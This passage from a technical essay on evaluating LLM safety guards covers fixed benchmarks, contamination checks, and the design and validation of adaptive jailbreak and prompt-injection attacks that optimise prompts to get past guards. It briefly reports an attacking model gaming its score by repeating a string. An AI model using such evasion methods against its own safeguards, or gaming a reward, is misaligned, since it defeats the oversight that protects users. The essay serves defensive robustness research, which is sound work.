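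The per-attack results also need care because the columns for AutoDAN and DAN, a hand-written jailbreak that gives the model an unrestricted persona, are identical for every system tested. The human annotators were unanimous on 92% of the DAN replies but 83% of the AutoDAN ones, so the two sets evidently differ, and one column is probably a copy of the other.

Poly-Guard's optimised items come closer to an adaptive test because they were designed to attack guards, and they got past most of the five guards that Kang and colleagues tested. Now that the items are public, however, they are also a fixed set. For a guard released later, they are attacks transferred from older guards, and its developer can train on them.

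### What developers report

The main reported scores for several open guards come from tests on fixed texts of this kind. The table also includes independent results for Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, from Suleymanov and colleagues, who compared them with their own system.

| System | Who reports the result | Fixed texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Its developer | Seven English prompt sets | Average F1 of 90.0%, using the better mode for each set |
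| Granite Guardian | Its developer | Benchmarks of harmful content | AUROC of 0.871 |
| WildGuard | Its developer | 2,000 jailbreak prompts sent to a guarded chat model | The model complied with 2.4% |
| CourtGuard | Its developer | Eight sets of prompts and replies | Average accuracy of 87% and F1 of 86% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Suleymanov and colleagues | The same eight sets | Average accuracy of 82% and F1 of 78% |
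| Llama Guard 4 | Suleymanov and colleagues | The same eight sets | Average accuracy of 77% and F1 of 75% |

Nobody optimised the texts behind these figures against the guard being tested. The metrics also differ, so only the last three rows can be compared with one another. Even in those rows, the average gives the 50 AdvBenchM replies the same weight as roughly 450 items from WildGuard's data. The WildGuard model had an average accuracy of 86% and an F1 of 84% on the same eight sets, so CourtGuard leads a much simpler guard by one or two percentage points.

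Newer guards are also scored on fixed prompt sets. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard called ARBITER to write out the best case for a prompt being safe and the best case for it being unsafe before deciding. They trained one version on each of three public datasets and emphasise its gains on data from outside the training set. This test is harder than one on familiar data, and it gives a deployer some evidence of how the guard handles new topics and styles. But the prompts still come from fixed collections, so the "out-of-domain" results don't measure how ARBITER performs against an attacker who responds to it.

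### What fixed sets are good for

Fixed sets remain the best way to compare guards under identical conditions. Each text needs only one pass through the guard, and another laboratory can repeat the test without rebuilding an attack. Because every guard is tested on the same prompts, an evaluator can also list the ones that guard A misses and guard B catches, which is more informative than comparing two averages. An adaptive test does not allow this prompt-by-prompt comparison, because the search generates separate variants for each guard.

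Fixed sets are also useful for catching regressions, where a new version gets worse at something the old one did well. Kang and colleagues ran four generations of Llama Guard on texts covering 23 kinds of risk under Instagram's policies. Average F1 rose from 29% for the first generation to 61% for the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from under 5% to 69%. But F1 on hate speech fell from 78% to 73% between the third and fourth. A company can check for such drops before upgrading its guard by rerunning a stored set on each new version.

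A fixed set can also cover more requests than a resource-intensive search. Poly-Guard, for example, is large enough to show that guards do much better on hate speech, with an average F1 of 72% on the Instagram texts, than on people misrepresenting their identity, with 27%. Measuring false positives also requires a large fixed set, because harmless users don't adapt their messages to get flagged. An evaluator can barely distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 3% with 100 harmless prompts, but can do so clearly with several thousand.

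A fixed set can show that a guard is not robust. An attacker can always submit the stored prompts unchanged, so every failure on the set is also a failure under attack. Llama Guard 3 let through 591 of 600 ActorAttack conversations, which is enough to conclude, without running a search, that the guard as Min and colleagues used it offers almost no protection against that method. The guard stopped 97 of 100 stored GCG prompts, but whether it would stop a GCG search that used its own gradients is still an open question.

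## Testing a guard on prompts it has not seen

Before running an adaptive attack against a guard, an evaluator can test the guard on unpublished prompts and compare the result with its public score. The guard may do worse on the new prompts for two reasons. It may have been trained on the public test prompts or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination, and this makes the public score too high even for prompts of the same kind. Or the new prompts may differ from the public ones in topic, wording or style, which researchers call distribution shift. In that case, the public score may be accurate for familiar prompts but a poor guide to how the guard handles other prompts.

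### Checking for contamination

The easiest check is to read the developer's list of training data. The Hugging Face page for Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, a small open detector, lists seven datasets. One is a public jailbreak collection that Young also uses as a source of test prompts, so a high score on that collection would be weak evidence that this detector can catch prompts it has not seen.

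If the training texts are available, the evaluator can search them for copies of the test prompts. Exact matches are easy to find, but finding near matches requires an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so a program can measure how similar two texts are. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared 18 datasets of attacks and harmless texts in this way. About 10.5% of the texts were exact duplicates across datasets, but all the duplicates were harmless phrases and email headers.

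Most guards, however, start from a general language model whose training data only its developer can inspect. *Gate AI* (2026) argues that the well-known public prompt-injection sets are almost certainly in the training data of any modern detector built on such a model. Training on a prompt as unlabelled web text probably raises a guard's score on that prompt less than training on it after the guard's developer has labelled it unsafe, but an evaluator can't easily tell how much less.

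Statistical tests offer some indirect evidence of whether a text was in a model's training data. One of them, Min-K% Prob, looks at the words in a text to which the model assigns the lowest probability, on the theory that an unfamiliar text will contain a few very improbable words. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) used it on the chat model Llama 2 7B and concluded that several fine-tuning datasets were unlikely to have been in its training data. The same test could run on a guard that generates text, but not directly on a detector like Protect AI's, which outputs only a classification. The test also provides only weak evidence about any single prompt.

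The most reliable test uses prompts written after the guard's training ended. *Gate AI* lists this test as future work, along with comparing a detector's score on each dataset with how often that dataset appears in public text.

### Checking for distribution shift

Fomin's main experiment tests for distribution shift by holding out one whole dataset at a time. Its classifiers take a language model's internal activations as input, unlike the guards discussed so far, but the method works for any classifier. In ordinary cross-validation, the evaluator shuffles prompts from all the datasets together, trains on four fifths and tests on the rest. Fomin's classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on this test. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. For the other three models, it fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

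The combined figure may exaggerate the problem, because it pools results from 17 separately trained classifiers whose scores may not be on the same scale. Results for single datasets avoid this pooling. On a large set of attempts to extract a password, accuracy was 99.5% when the training data included other prompts from the same source and 79.4% when it did not. On another set, the drop was 1.2 points.

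The drop occurs partly because datasets are easy to recognise. Fomin trained a classifier to guess which dataset a text came from, and it was right up to 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless texts, so knowing the source was enough to label their texts correctly. But the drop persisted on datasets that mix the two, and none of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried came close to removing it.

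Leaving datasets out requires retraining the guard, so it is mainly a check for developers. An outside evaluator can approximate this by testing on datasets the developer didn't use.

Neither check alone shows why a score fell. To find out, an evaluator can write two new sets, one that closely imitates the public prompts and one that uses different kinds of prompts. Suppose a guard flags 92% of the public prompts, 88% of the imitations and 45% of the different ones. Contamination would then explain about 4 points of the fall, and the change in the prompts would explain the other 43. The studies below each use only one new set, so their results can't separate the two causes.

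### Young's ten guards

Young tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Many of the new prompts present a request as a corporate security test or academic research. Others appeal to sympathy or are meant to override the system's instructions.

Accuracy fell for every guard. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on the public prompts, dropped from 91.0% to 33.8%, and WildGuard from 87.1% to 41.5%. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest decline, from 56.2% to 49.7%. The prompts with a corporate setting were the hardest, and no guard caught more than a quarter of them. Young suggests that the guards may have overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on them, but acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination.

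The public part of the test seems to contain a much larger share of harmless prompts than the new part, which changes some of these results. The rows of Young's dataset table add up to 610 harmless prompts, but the stated total is 510, probably because the table includes 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts that were not in the test. The 1,300 public prompts supposedly came from three collections, but those supply only 800 harmful prompts. The total reaches 1,300 only if the public part also includes 500 harmless conversations from OpenAssistant, a collection of ordinary chatbot exchanges. Harmless texts would then make up 38% of the public part and 7% of the new part, so a guard that clears almost everything would score much higher on the public part without being any better at detecting harmful prompts.

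Young's other figures make it possible to remove the harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 82.0% of the 935 harmful prompts, which is 767. It was right on 33.8% of the 145 new prompts, which is 49. Ten of the new prompts were harmless, and if the guard correctly cleared h of them, the shares of harmful prompts that it flagged are

$$\text{public} = \frac{767 - (49 - h)}{800}, \qquad \text{new} = \frac{49 - h}{135}, \qquad 0 \le h \le 10$$

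The unknown h leaves a range instead of a single figure. The same calculation for three other guards gives the following.

| Guard | Young's accuracy, public | Young's accuracy, new | Harmful prompts flagged, public | Harmful prompts flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
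| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop for Qwen3Guard-8B remains almost unchanged, but the reported 26-point drop for Llama Guard 3 8B mostly disappears. Llama Guard missed nearly four fifths of the harmful prompts in the public collections and about as many of the new ones.

The labels are a more serious problem. Young wrote the new prompts, and some of those labelled harmful look harmless. One asks for a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family. Another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Young's error counts show that the study treated nearly all prompts of this borderline type as harmful. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but their labels may not match the policies the guards were built to apply, so a guard that cleared the question about chemicals may have been right.

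Wrong labels seem unlikely to explain the whole 54-point drop in Qwen3Guard-8B's detection rate. If every new prompt it flagged was truly harmful, at least 80 of the 135 new prompts would have to be mislabeled for its detection rate to match the 90% on public prompts. But several of the published examples are mild enough that the true drop could be well below 54 points. The sample is also small. Young gives a margin of error of about 8 points for the new prompts, which covers chance variation but not wrong labels or one author's choice of tricks.

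A deployer needs a guard with a high detection rate on new prompts and an acceptable false positive rate. A small drop in performance on new prompts guarantees neither, since a guard that flagged texts at random would show no drop. Young therefore gives poor advice in recommending that guards be judged mainly by how well they generalise, and in suggesting that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Llama Guard 3 1B might suit a deployer who expects new attacks. Both guards flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts.

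The Granite model's results may also reflect its tendency to answer the user instead of giving a verdict. Young found that it did this in 11.1% of cases and that NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did so in 13.6%. The practical risk is that the deployer's software treats a long answer as a verdict that the prompt is safe and lets it through. Young is concerned that the guard could itself become a source of harmful content, but this would happen only if the software showed the guard's output to the user, which it normally has no reason to do.

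### A detector that fell from 1.000 to 0.000

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger fall. They compared their small detector for jailbreaks and prompt injection with others, including Protect AI's. Protect AI's detector had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the project, but an F1 of 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, the 200 paired requests from JailbreakBench. They call this evidence of memorisation because, as they acknowledge, the 50 prompts may reproduce publicly known attacks.

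But the two sets test different things. The 50 prompts include jailbreaks and prompt injections, while JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests with no added attack. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the model as a detector of prompt injection and warns that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". A request for a phishing email is harmful, but it contains no attempt to manipulate a model's instructions, so a prompt injection detector shouldn't be expected to flag it.

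Fomin's results support this explanation. They include the same detector and Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content.

| Kind of text | Flagged by Protect AI's detector | Flagged by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 73.6% | 28.9% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 15.2% |
| Harmless texts | 4.2% | 3.0% |

The plain requests in Fomin's data came from AdvBench and HarmBench, so the score of zero isn't unique to JBB-Behaviors. The detector also caught most of the jailbreaks, despite the warning on its model card. Memorisation may have contributed to its perfect score on the 50 prompts, but the fall to zero doesn't show that it did. A fair test would have used new prompt injections.

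The F1 of 0.000 also depends on the threshold. Neves and colleagues say they tried a range of thresholds and reported each model's best F1. But on a set that is half harmful, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.667, so a full range of thresholds could not have produced a best score of 0.000. The detector's AUROC on the set was 0.600, slightly better than chance.

GuardNet's F1 fell from 0.92 on the 50 prompts to 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, even at the best of several thresholds. At that threshold, it flagged 85% of the harmful requests and 53% of the harmless ones, which is only a little better than flagging everything. The 0.92 was also partly due to the choice of threshold, since the score was 0.77 at the default of 0.5. Neves and colleagues themselves warn against tuning a threshold on the final test set.

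### Test sets that someone keeps renewing

A test set stops being unseen once its owner publishes it, and even a private set loses some value if a developer repeatedly adjusts the guard to raise its score. Attackers' methods also change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) followed jailbreaks over ten months and found that a detector's recall fell from 99.8% to 94.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This decline is much smaller than the one Young reported, but the share of missed jailbreaks still rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The study covers only general-purpose jailbreaks in a single message, and other kinds of attack may change faster.

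New prompts can come from the traffic of a running system. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from the Chinese security company Sangfor whose developers retrain it whenever a new kind of threat gets through. Between April and June 2026, 15 threats required retraining. Ming and colleagues built test sets for six of them, mostly from real traffic. Three of the six disguise familiar harms in new ways, using classical Chinese, role play or mathematical notation. The other three are harms the guard had not been trained to recognise: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice and help with gambling.

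Their results show how the current version of the guard did on each threat just before and just after its developers trained it on that threat.

| New threat | F1 before training on it | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% |
| False territorial claims | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| Role play | 87.3% | 98.4% |
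| Mathematical notation | 68.7% | 97.0% |

Throughout these six rounds, the guard's F1 on the public benchmark Aegis 2.0 stayed between 85.8% and 87.0%, so tracking that score alone would not have revealed the gaps or the repairs.

The "before" column is the better guide to how the guard handles a new kind of threat. For the "after" column, the developers used at least 30 real examples of the threat to generate about 4,000 training texts. They kept those examples out of the test set, so the guard had not been trained on the test prompts themselves, but it had been trained on the same kind of threat.

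Ming and colleagues say that the harmful texts in these sets are ones the deployed guard let through and that the harmless texts include ones it wrongly flagged, so the sets are not a neutral sample of new threats. The description can't be true of every text, since the version in use before the role-play round had an F1 of 87.3% on that round's set. But any selection of this kind makes the Sangfor guard look worse than it would on all its traffic. It may also make the sets harder or easier for other companies' guards, depending on whether they make the same mistakes.

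Other guards' scores also depend on whether the form or the content of a prompt is new. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 93% on classical Chinese, 86% on role play and 78% on mathematical notation. It scored lower on the new harms, with 63% for gambling, 55% for safety advice and 21% for territorial claims. A false statement that a Chinese city belongs to South Korea may violate Sangfor's policy but not Qwen3Guard's. The score for territorial claims, like Llama Guard 4's on the EU AI Act, therefore probably reflects the policy more than resistance to jailbreaks.

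Ming and colleagues have published their test sets, so others can check the results, but the prompts no longer count as unseen when testing future guards. Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping each set private until they have written a new one, then publishing the old one. They should record when they wrote each prompt, have people who know the guard's policy check the labels, and include new harmless prompts in the same style. The guard's developer should get the overall results but not the prompts the guard missed, at least until the evaluator retires the set.

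### Nobody has tried to beat this guard

As with any fixed set, a low score on a well-made unseen set is strong evidence of weakness. A high score rules out memorisation of those prompts and shows that the guard can handle some unfamiliar ones. It doesn't show how the guard performs when an attacker sees its verdict and revises the prompt. Young wrote prompts expecting them to fool guards, but nobody rewrote the ones that a particular guard caught. Fomin says that holding out datasets tests a guard against a shift in the data, not against an adaptive attacker.

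Ming and colleagues' data give a hint of how much a search might matter. Besides the requests in classical Chinese from real traffic, they made 500 with CC-BOS, a published attack that searches for effective wording. This second set has no harmless texts, so precision is always 100% and recall follows directly from F1:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 of 61% on the CC-BOS set means that it flagged 44% of the requests. On the requests from real traffic, its F1 of 93% implies a recall of at least 88%, because precision can't exceed 100%. The two sets use different underlying requests, so the search may not explain the whole difference. Every guard was tested on the same 500 texts, so an attacker who adapted to Qwen3Guard-8B could still rework the 44% that it caught.

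## Attacking the guard itself: designing an adaptive test and checking its strength

An adaptive test is easy to get wrong. The method came from research on image classifiers, where many early tests that researchers called adaptive were too weak to find the flaws in the defenses they tested.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Small changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier mislabel it. By 2017, several research groups had built detectors to flag pictures altered in this way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors and defeated all of them with attacks tailored to them. They first altered pictures to fool the classifier alone, as an attacker who didn't know about the detector would. On images of handwritten digits, two of the detectors caught about 98% of these pictures. They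 then attacked the classifier and the detector together and evaded both detectors every time, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

Some tailored attacks failed at first. One detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and flagged any picture whose label was unstable. It still caught 60% of the pictures from the first tailored attack, because the attack's objective, the quantity the search optimizes, was so badly scaled that the search made little progress. With a new objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt could have published the 60% detection rate and greatly overstated the detector's robustness.

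A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that their developers claimed could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on making the gradients useless, which stopped the standard attacks without removing the underlying weakness. Attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The developers of one defence, which randomly resized and padded each picture, had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

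By 2020, almost every new defence came with an adaptive test, but the tests were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences, nearly all of which had been through such a test. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

The field concluded from this that testers should design the attack after the defence is finished. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by someone who knows how it works and is restricted only by the threat model. A developer who patches a guard after a test therefore needs a new attack on the patched guard, because rerunning the old successful variants shows only whether the patch covers them.

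This rule applies to guards better than the original tools do. A program can change an image by tiny amounts and follow the gradient fairly smoothly, but text changes a word at a time, and one word can shift the result unpredictably. Automatic attacks on text are more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the defence, so a low success rate needs more scrutiny.

### How the attack searches

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes variants, scores them against the defence, selects the most promising, and uses those to update the search. In a test of Harbour, the imaginary guard from earlier, a program might propose several rewordings of a request, get Harbour's score for each, and discard any that no longer ask for the same thing. The lowest-scoring of the rest would then guide the next round.

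The loop can take four forms, which differ mainly in who or what proposes the variants.

| Form | Source of new variants | Signal needed | Reliability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculations from the model's gradients | Weights | Poor on text | About 256,000 queries to optimise one short string with GCG |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model that trains on the results of its attempts | The defended system's outputs and a numerical score | Starts badly, then often improves sharply, but may learn to exploit the score | Training the attacking model |
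| Search | A language model that sees earlier attempts and their results, but doesn't train on them | Scores or written feedback | Good against most defences, but varies from run to run | A median of 13 to 110 queries to a first success, plus the cost of the language model |
| Human | People | Often just the outcome of each attempt | Best when many people take part, uneven for individuals | Wages or prizes, and time |

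The query counts for search come from Nasr and colleagues' prompt injection tests. They exclude cases where the search failed, so they understate the typical effort.

A search that receives only success or failure for each attempt has little information about whether it is getting closer, so it is essentially random. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Someone testing an open guard can use the guard's own score instead, but should record it without rounding. If every candidate's score is rounded to 1.00, the search can't identify the one closest to the threshold, and it will fail much as Carlini and Wagner's first objective did.

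Search is the sensible first attack on an open guard because it needs no gradients or training. Nasr and colleagues tried two search algorithms and doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each of the thirteen defences they tested needed its own analysis. Language models have weakened that conclusion a little. In Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning tests, the attacking model received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Their search program, given full details of MELON, quickly found a strategy aimed at how MELON works. But people still chose which attack to run on each defence and how to score the attempts, the same decisions that had gone wrong in the image tests.

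### Generic attacks and attacks on the guard

If a program optimises a prompt against only the chat model, that prompt is a transferred attack on the guard, like most of the prompts in the fixed sets. A defence that fails this kind of test will also fail harder ones, so Carlini and Wagner still run it first, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness.

To attack the guard itself, the evaluator must include the guard in the search objective. In a guard-only test, the search should lower the score s(v) to the threshold while the variant still makes the original request. An end-to-end test must also account for the chat model's reply. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the objective must be consistent, meaning that a better value always brings the attack closer to success.

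An objective can easily fail this requirement, as an invented example shows. Suppose the guard's threshold is 0.5, and a program rates how fully a variant preserves the request on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.6 as the minimum. Variant A has a guard score of 0.01 and a rating of 0.30, while variant B has a guard score of 0.45 and a rating of 0.70. Both get past the guard, but only B preserves enough of the request to succeed. If the objective is the rating plus one minus the guard score, however, A gets 1.29 and B gets 1.25, so the search keeps A. The search may continue to favor texts that pass the guard because they no longer contain a harmful request, and a larger budget won't fix this. The evaluator would then report a low success rate and attribute it to the guard.

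Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, measured how much the objective matters when everything else stays the same. They attacked a defence that works inside the chat model, not a guard, and makes the model less likely to open its reply with words that tend to lead to harmful content. For each of 100 harmful requests, they chose from the same nine jailbreak methods twice, once for the highest estimated risk of a harmful reply before the defence acted and once for the highest estimated risk afterwards. Both choices used the same sampled replies, and Zhou and Wang used separate samples to set up the defence and to measure the outcome.

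| Chat model | Risk with the defence on, method chosen by risk before the defence | Risk with the defence on, method chosen by risk after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 57% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 3.7% | 4.4% |

With the defence off, the methods chosen with the defence in mind were slightly weaker on Gemma 3 than the other methods, with a risk of 91% compared with 97%. An evaluator who ranked attacks on the undefended model would have chosen the wrong ones for testing the defence.

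Much of the gain on Gemma 3 probably came from breaking ties. The two rules shared no preferred method in only 14.1% of the comparisons, and even if the risk had risen from 0% to 100% in all of these, they would account for less than half of the 30-point gain. In the other comparisons, several methods had probably tied for the top under the first rule, and its average includes the ones that the defence then stopped. Several jailbreaks may work almost perfectly on an undefended chat model, so success there gives little basis for choosing which to try against a guard.

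The results for Qwen 3.8 are less clear. The defence held up well under both rules, and the first rule did better than the second when each had only 4 or 8 sampled replies per opening word instead of 16. An objective that includes the defence is harder to estimate, so with little data it can do worse than a simpler one.

### Checking that the attack is strong enough

A low success rate supports a claim of robustness only if the attack could have succeeded. Five checks help establish that it could have, and each failed check indicates a different fault.

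The attack should nearly always beat a similar target that lacks the defence. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) recommends this check for image defences. In an end-to-end test, the undefended target is the same chat model with no guard. For a guard that its developer has hardened against attacks, it is the version before hardening. If the attack often fails there too, its failure against the real guard is weak evidence that the guard is robust.

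*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests a detector built into a chat model by attacking it with suffixes optimised through the detector, which makes the attack adaptive. The detector flagged all 100 attacked prompts, and the attack succeeded on 1% of them. But without the detector, the attack succeeded only 15% of the time, so most of these prompts would have failed anyway.

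Nasr and colleagues' results for GPT-5 Mini need the same care. With no added defence, their search succeeded in 75% of cases, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A standard fixed attack succeeded in none of the GPT-5 Mini cases, with or without a defence, so a developer could put any detector in front of that model and report a perfect score against the fixed attack.

When no easier target exists, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes making one by building a near copy of the defence, planting a known weakness in the copy, and running the same attack on it. If the attack misses the planted weakness, the evaluator shouldn't trust it to find real ones. For a guard, an evaluator could train a copy to approve requests written in one style and see whether the attack finds that style. Finding an obvious planted weakness would not show that the attack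 can find a subtle one.

The software may also be at fault. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) lists unverified implementations and mismatched models among the causes of misleading robustness tests. Reproducing a published result with the attack code before using it on a new guard would catch many such errors.

An adaptive attack should get at least as many requests past the guard as the fixed set of stored jailbreaks does. If it gets fewer, the search has a poor starting point or explores too narrow a range of variants. The evaluator should add the stored prompts to the attacker's options and count an attack on a request as successful if any of the options works. Athalye and colleagues recommend combining attacks this way. If one attack succeeds on 50 of 100 requests and another succeeds on 30 of the others, the combined success rate is 80%, while the better attack alone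 would give 50%.

Even a search that responds to the defence can fail this check. Zhou and Wang built one that used the risk remaining after the defence as feedback. On Gemma 4 it reached 39.7%, about the same as the 39.6% from the best single method among the nine. Choosing the best of the nine separately for each request had given 64%. The figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough that testing with the search alone would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

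Giving the attacker more attempts or more freedom to change the text should not lower the success rate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats any such fall as a sign that the attack is flawed. Evaluators can check for this by comparing separate runs with different limits, allowing for chance. A single run won't show the problem if a request counts as a successful attack once any variant gets through, because the total then can't go down, however bad the search is. More access to the guard should not lower the success rate either. If prompts optimised on another model get past the guard more often than prompts optimised on the guard directly, something is wrong with the direct attack.

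A success rate that stops rising is harder to interpret, because the search may be stuck. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, although they allowed it 800. They suspect that several searches in parallel would have gained more than one longer search.

For image attacks, Athalye and colleagues suggest removing the limit on changes, because an attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed. A guard evaluator can do something similar by temporarily dropping the rule that the modified prompt must still make the harmful request. The search should then succeed almost every time, since it could turn the request into a harmless one. If it doesn't, the search loop isn't working.

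As controls, the evaluator should also resubmit the flagged requests unchanged and with neutral filler about as long as the attack's additions. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, neither control got any of 75 flagged requests past the guard, so length alone could not explain the attack's success. If filler had worked on 30% of them, the guard would have been sensitive to almost any change, and only success above that 30% could have been credited to the attack.

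Resubmitting requests unchanged matters most for guards whose verdicts vary from one run to the next, as they can when a guard writes out its reasoning first. Suppose such a guard clears a harmful request by chance 1% of the time. Over 800 independent attempts, the probability that it does so at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{800} \approx 99.97\%$$

If the guard's verdict on the same request varies between submissions, an attack that makes many attempts could seem almost perfect even if its wording has no effect. This is a real weakness, because an attacker can also resubmit a request. The remedy is to make the verdict stable, and training the guard on the "successful" variants would be pointless. The control, which resubmits the original request unchanged, therefore needs as many attempts per request as the attack gets.

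A related control applies the attack's changes to harmless requests. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, an early version of the detector for one model flagged 100% of harmless prompts placed inside a jailbreak template. It was reacting to the template, so it would have scored perfectly on harmful prompts in the same template. A guard that flags every prompt with the attack's changes will have a low miss rate, but it will also block ordinary users who happen to write in that style.

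A person should read the variants that got through, because a search can exploit mistakes in the scoring as easily as mistakes in the guard. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an attack succeeded if it got a model to output a certain term. The attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score by exploiting a known tendency of language models but revealed nothing about the defence. For this reason, they checked all their reported attacks by hand.

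In the invented example from the start, the search got 80 of 95 flagged requests past the guard. If a reader finds that 12 of those 80 no longer ask for anything harmful, the miss rate under attack drops from 85% to

$$\frac{5 + 68}{100} = 73\%$$

The true rate may still be higher, since the search probably stopped on those 12 requests once they were wrongly scored as successes. The evaluator should correct the scoring and rerun the search on them.

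Readers should also look at a sample of the variants that an automatic judge rejected. If the judge is a language model similar to the guard, wording that hides a harmful request from the guard may hide it from the judge too. The judge would then record a successful attack as harmless, making the guard look stronger than it is.

An attack can pass all these checks and still be weak. Several of the checks were among the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed for image defences, and other researchers began to treat the absence of those signs as proof that a test was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, particularly for defences that add random noise. People who attack the guard independently can find weaknesses that both the search and the checks missed.

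### Why human testers remain part of the test

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, then compared the results with those of their search. The two overlapped on 29 scenarios, each of which paired a prompt injection task with a particular model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios within 800 queries, while at least one participant succeeded in each. The participants weren't told which defences they might face, so they relied on watching how the system responded.

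The comparison favours the humans, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. Up to about 500 people worked on each scenario, while the search had one run. If a single run has a 30% chance of succeeding on a hard scenario, five independent runs have a combined chance of

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

and hundreds would almost certainly succeed. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two. The evidence suggests that a large, varied group finds weaknesses that one automated run misses. It doesn't show that a typical human tester is better than a program.

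The success rate of human submissions is also a poor measure of a defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with the detector PromptGuard in place. A detector that only blocks suspicious text is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The difference more likely reflects who took part and how they used their attempts, since some people submit many poor prompts and others keep refining one that already works. Counting the scenarios in which anyone succeeded avoids this problem, though it still depends on how many people tried.

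People are useful partly because they can change approach after a few failures, while an automated search may use hundreds of queries on versions of the same idea. Nasr and colleagues advise developers, who are often best placed to know their defence's weak points, to try breaking it by hand. They also want companies to give outside testers full details of the defences. For a guard, this means providing the weights, the policy and a way to see the score.

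These scenarios all involved prompt injection against AI agents, so the gap between human and automated attackers may differ for harmful requests sent to a guard. An evaluator can check this at modest cost by giving human testers the requests on which the search failed. If the testers get several past the guard, the low success rate was partly due to a weak search, and the evaluator can start another search from their prompts.

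## Setting the attack budget

Harbour's claim allowed the attacker up to 20,000 scored variants per request. That is too few for a normal run of the gradient attack GCG, which scores 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce one string of about 20 tokens. Under Harbour's limit, GCG would have to stop after 39 steps. A language model that rewrites requests may succeed within a few dozen attempts, or stop making progress long before it reaches 20,000. Because the same limit can affect attacks so differently, an evaluator has to set the budget with a particular attack and attacker in mind.

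### Units of budget

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per request | Complete tries at one harmful request | Preparation, and anything the attack learns from other requests |
| Guard queries | Texts that the guard scores | The work of writing and rating the variants |
| Steps times candidates | Variants that an optimiser scores | The size of the model, the length of the text, and earlier runs to tune the settings |
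| Floating-point operations | Arithmetic in all the models involved | Human design work, and obstacles such as rate limits and bans |
| Money | Bills for computing and model access, wages, prizes | Unpaid work, and changes in price |
| Human hours | Time that people spend on the attack | Their skill, tools and knowledge of the guard |

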